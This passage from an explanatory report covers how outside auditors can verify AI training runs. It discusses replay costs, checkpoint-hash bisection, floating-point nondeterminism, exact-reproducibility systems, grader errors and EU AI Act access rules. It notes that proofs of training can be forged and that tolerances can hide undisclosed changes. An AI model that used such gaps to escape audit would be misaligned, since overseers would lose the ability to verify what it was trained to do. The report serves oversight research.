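Checking every step of a training run takes a lot of computing time. For most of the OPEN-1B run, 48 GPUs took about 28 seconds per step. One GPU of the same kind would need about 22 minutes to replay a step and about 3.7 years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps. With ordinary fine-tuning records, checking one step can require replaying earlier ones. Xia and colleagues start from the nearest earlier checkpoint and replay every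 step up to the one they want to check.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) suggests a different arrangement for when a client already suspects the company that trained its model. An auditor repeats the whole run and compares checkpoint hashes with the company's. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning only the short stretch where the two runs first diverged, but the auditor must first repeat the complete run.

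Researchers have shown that some proposed proofs of training can be forged, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes.

### When an honest replay doesn't match

Replay is hard because different hardware adds numbers in different orders and rounds after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits than this, but they add up enormous numbers of values. The order can also change with how the program divides the work.

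The differences aren't always negligible. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy shifted by up to nine percentage points when the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation changed. The problem is worse with the low-precision number formats that make training cheaper. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its next-token predictions with 4-bit numbers as with the usual 16-bit numbers.

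In reinforcement learning, a tiny change in a probability can also change a sampled token, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. An auditor can avoid this by replaying the update with stored rollouts, but then has to check that the right checkpoint generated them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that makes this check using a short fingerprint of the model's internal activity at each token, with some tolerance for hardware differences.

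A tolerance wide enough for honest hardware differences may also hide small undisclosed changes, so an exact match is much better evidence. Several recent systems achieve exact matches under particular conditions:

| System | What matches exactly | Running time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training on three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the trainer |
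| Donaghy and colleagues | Training steps on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 4-bit training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with the work divided in different ways | 1.12 to 1.61 times with larger inputs |

The running times have different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. Srivastava and colleagues' largest model had only 117 million parameters, and Rhyner and colleagues checked for exact matches over 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model.

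Srivastava and colleagues compute with extra digits and then round, which usually removes the differences between GPUs. Occasionally two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices where necessary. Donaghy and colleagues make every machine add in the same order. Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, so the order doesn't matter. Ordinary hardware already computes most 4-bit sums exactly, so their program recomputes only those that aren't certain to be exact. For some operations, though, it uses slower exact arithmetic throughout.

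Developers have their own reasons to want the sampler and trainer to agree exactly, because a mismatch can destabilise training. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical mismatch in a token's log-probability was 65% to 96% as large as the change from one training step. In a 300-step test, the ordinary run's accuracy on a maths competition peaked at 34.3% and then collapsed to 2.2%, while a run without the mismatch kept improving. The paper's system removes the mismatch and takes 0.98 to 1.04 times as long per step as the ordinary software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports using reproducible computations in pretraining, later training and deployment, with minimal loss of speed. If developers adopt these methods to keep training stable, auditors may get exact replay with little extra computing time.

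Even a perfect replay can't show that the grader was right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* compares two runs that have the same grader, starting model and random choices, but differ in which answers are actually correct. If neither run receives any other information about correctness, their records are identical. To know whether a run rewarded correct answers, an auditor therefore has to check some of the answers independently.

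### What outsiders receive

Few outsiders get the records needed for replay. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include the training methods, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers must therefore state the declared objective, but the annex doesn't explicitly require the grader, stored rollouts or checkpoints. A provider could describe its intentions accurately without giving a regulator enough to find a bug like the flipped sign.

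The provider must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of information, which doesn't include what the model is designed to optimise for. The public receives only a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

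The European Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documentation isn't enough to judge whether the provider is complying or if the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Independent researchers have no similar right of their own under the EU AI Act, so they depend on what developers publish or agree to share, as Redwood Research did when it reviewed OpenAI's account of its faulty graders.

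Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot from a public release. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Its developers claimed that training the network on its own predictions works better than always giving it the true previous state. The reviewers trained their own versions and confirmed this for long predictions, with lower error on all ten recordings they had held back. For predictions one step ahead, always giving the network the true previous state worked better.

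The reviewers were less able to establish how the developers had trained the released checkpoint. No released file lists the data the developers used, so the reviewers couldn't treat any recording as new to that checkpoint. They also noticed that the network's estimate of its own uncertainty shrinks at a steady rate during training. At that rate, it would take at least 45,737 iterations to get from the released starting point to the value stored in the checkpoint, but the developers' paper reports 2,500. The paper's first author explained that the released code differed by several revisions from the setup that had trained the checkpoint, and the reviewers accepted this as a gap in the documentation.
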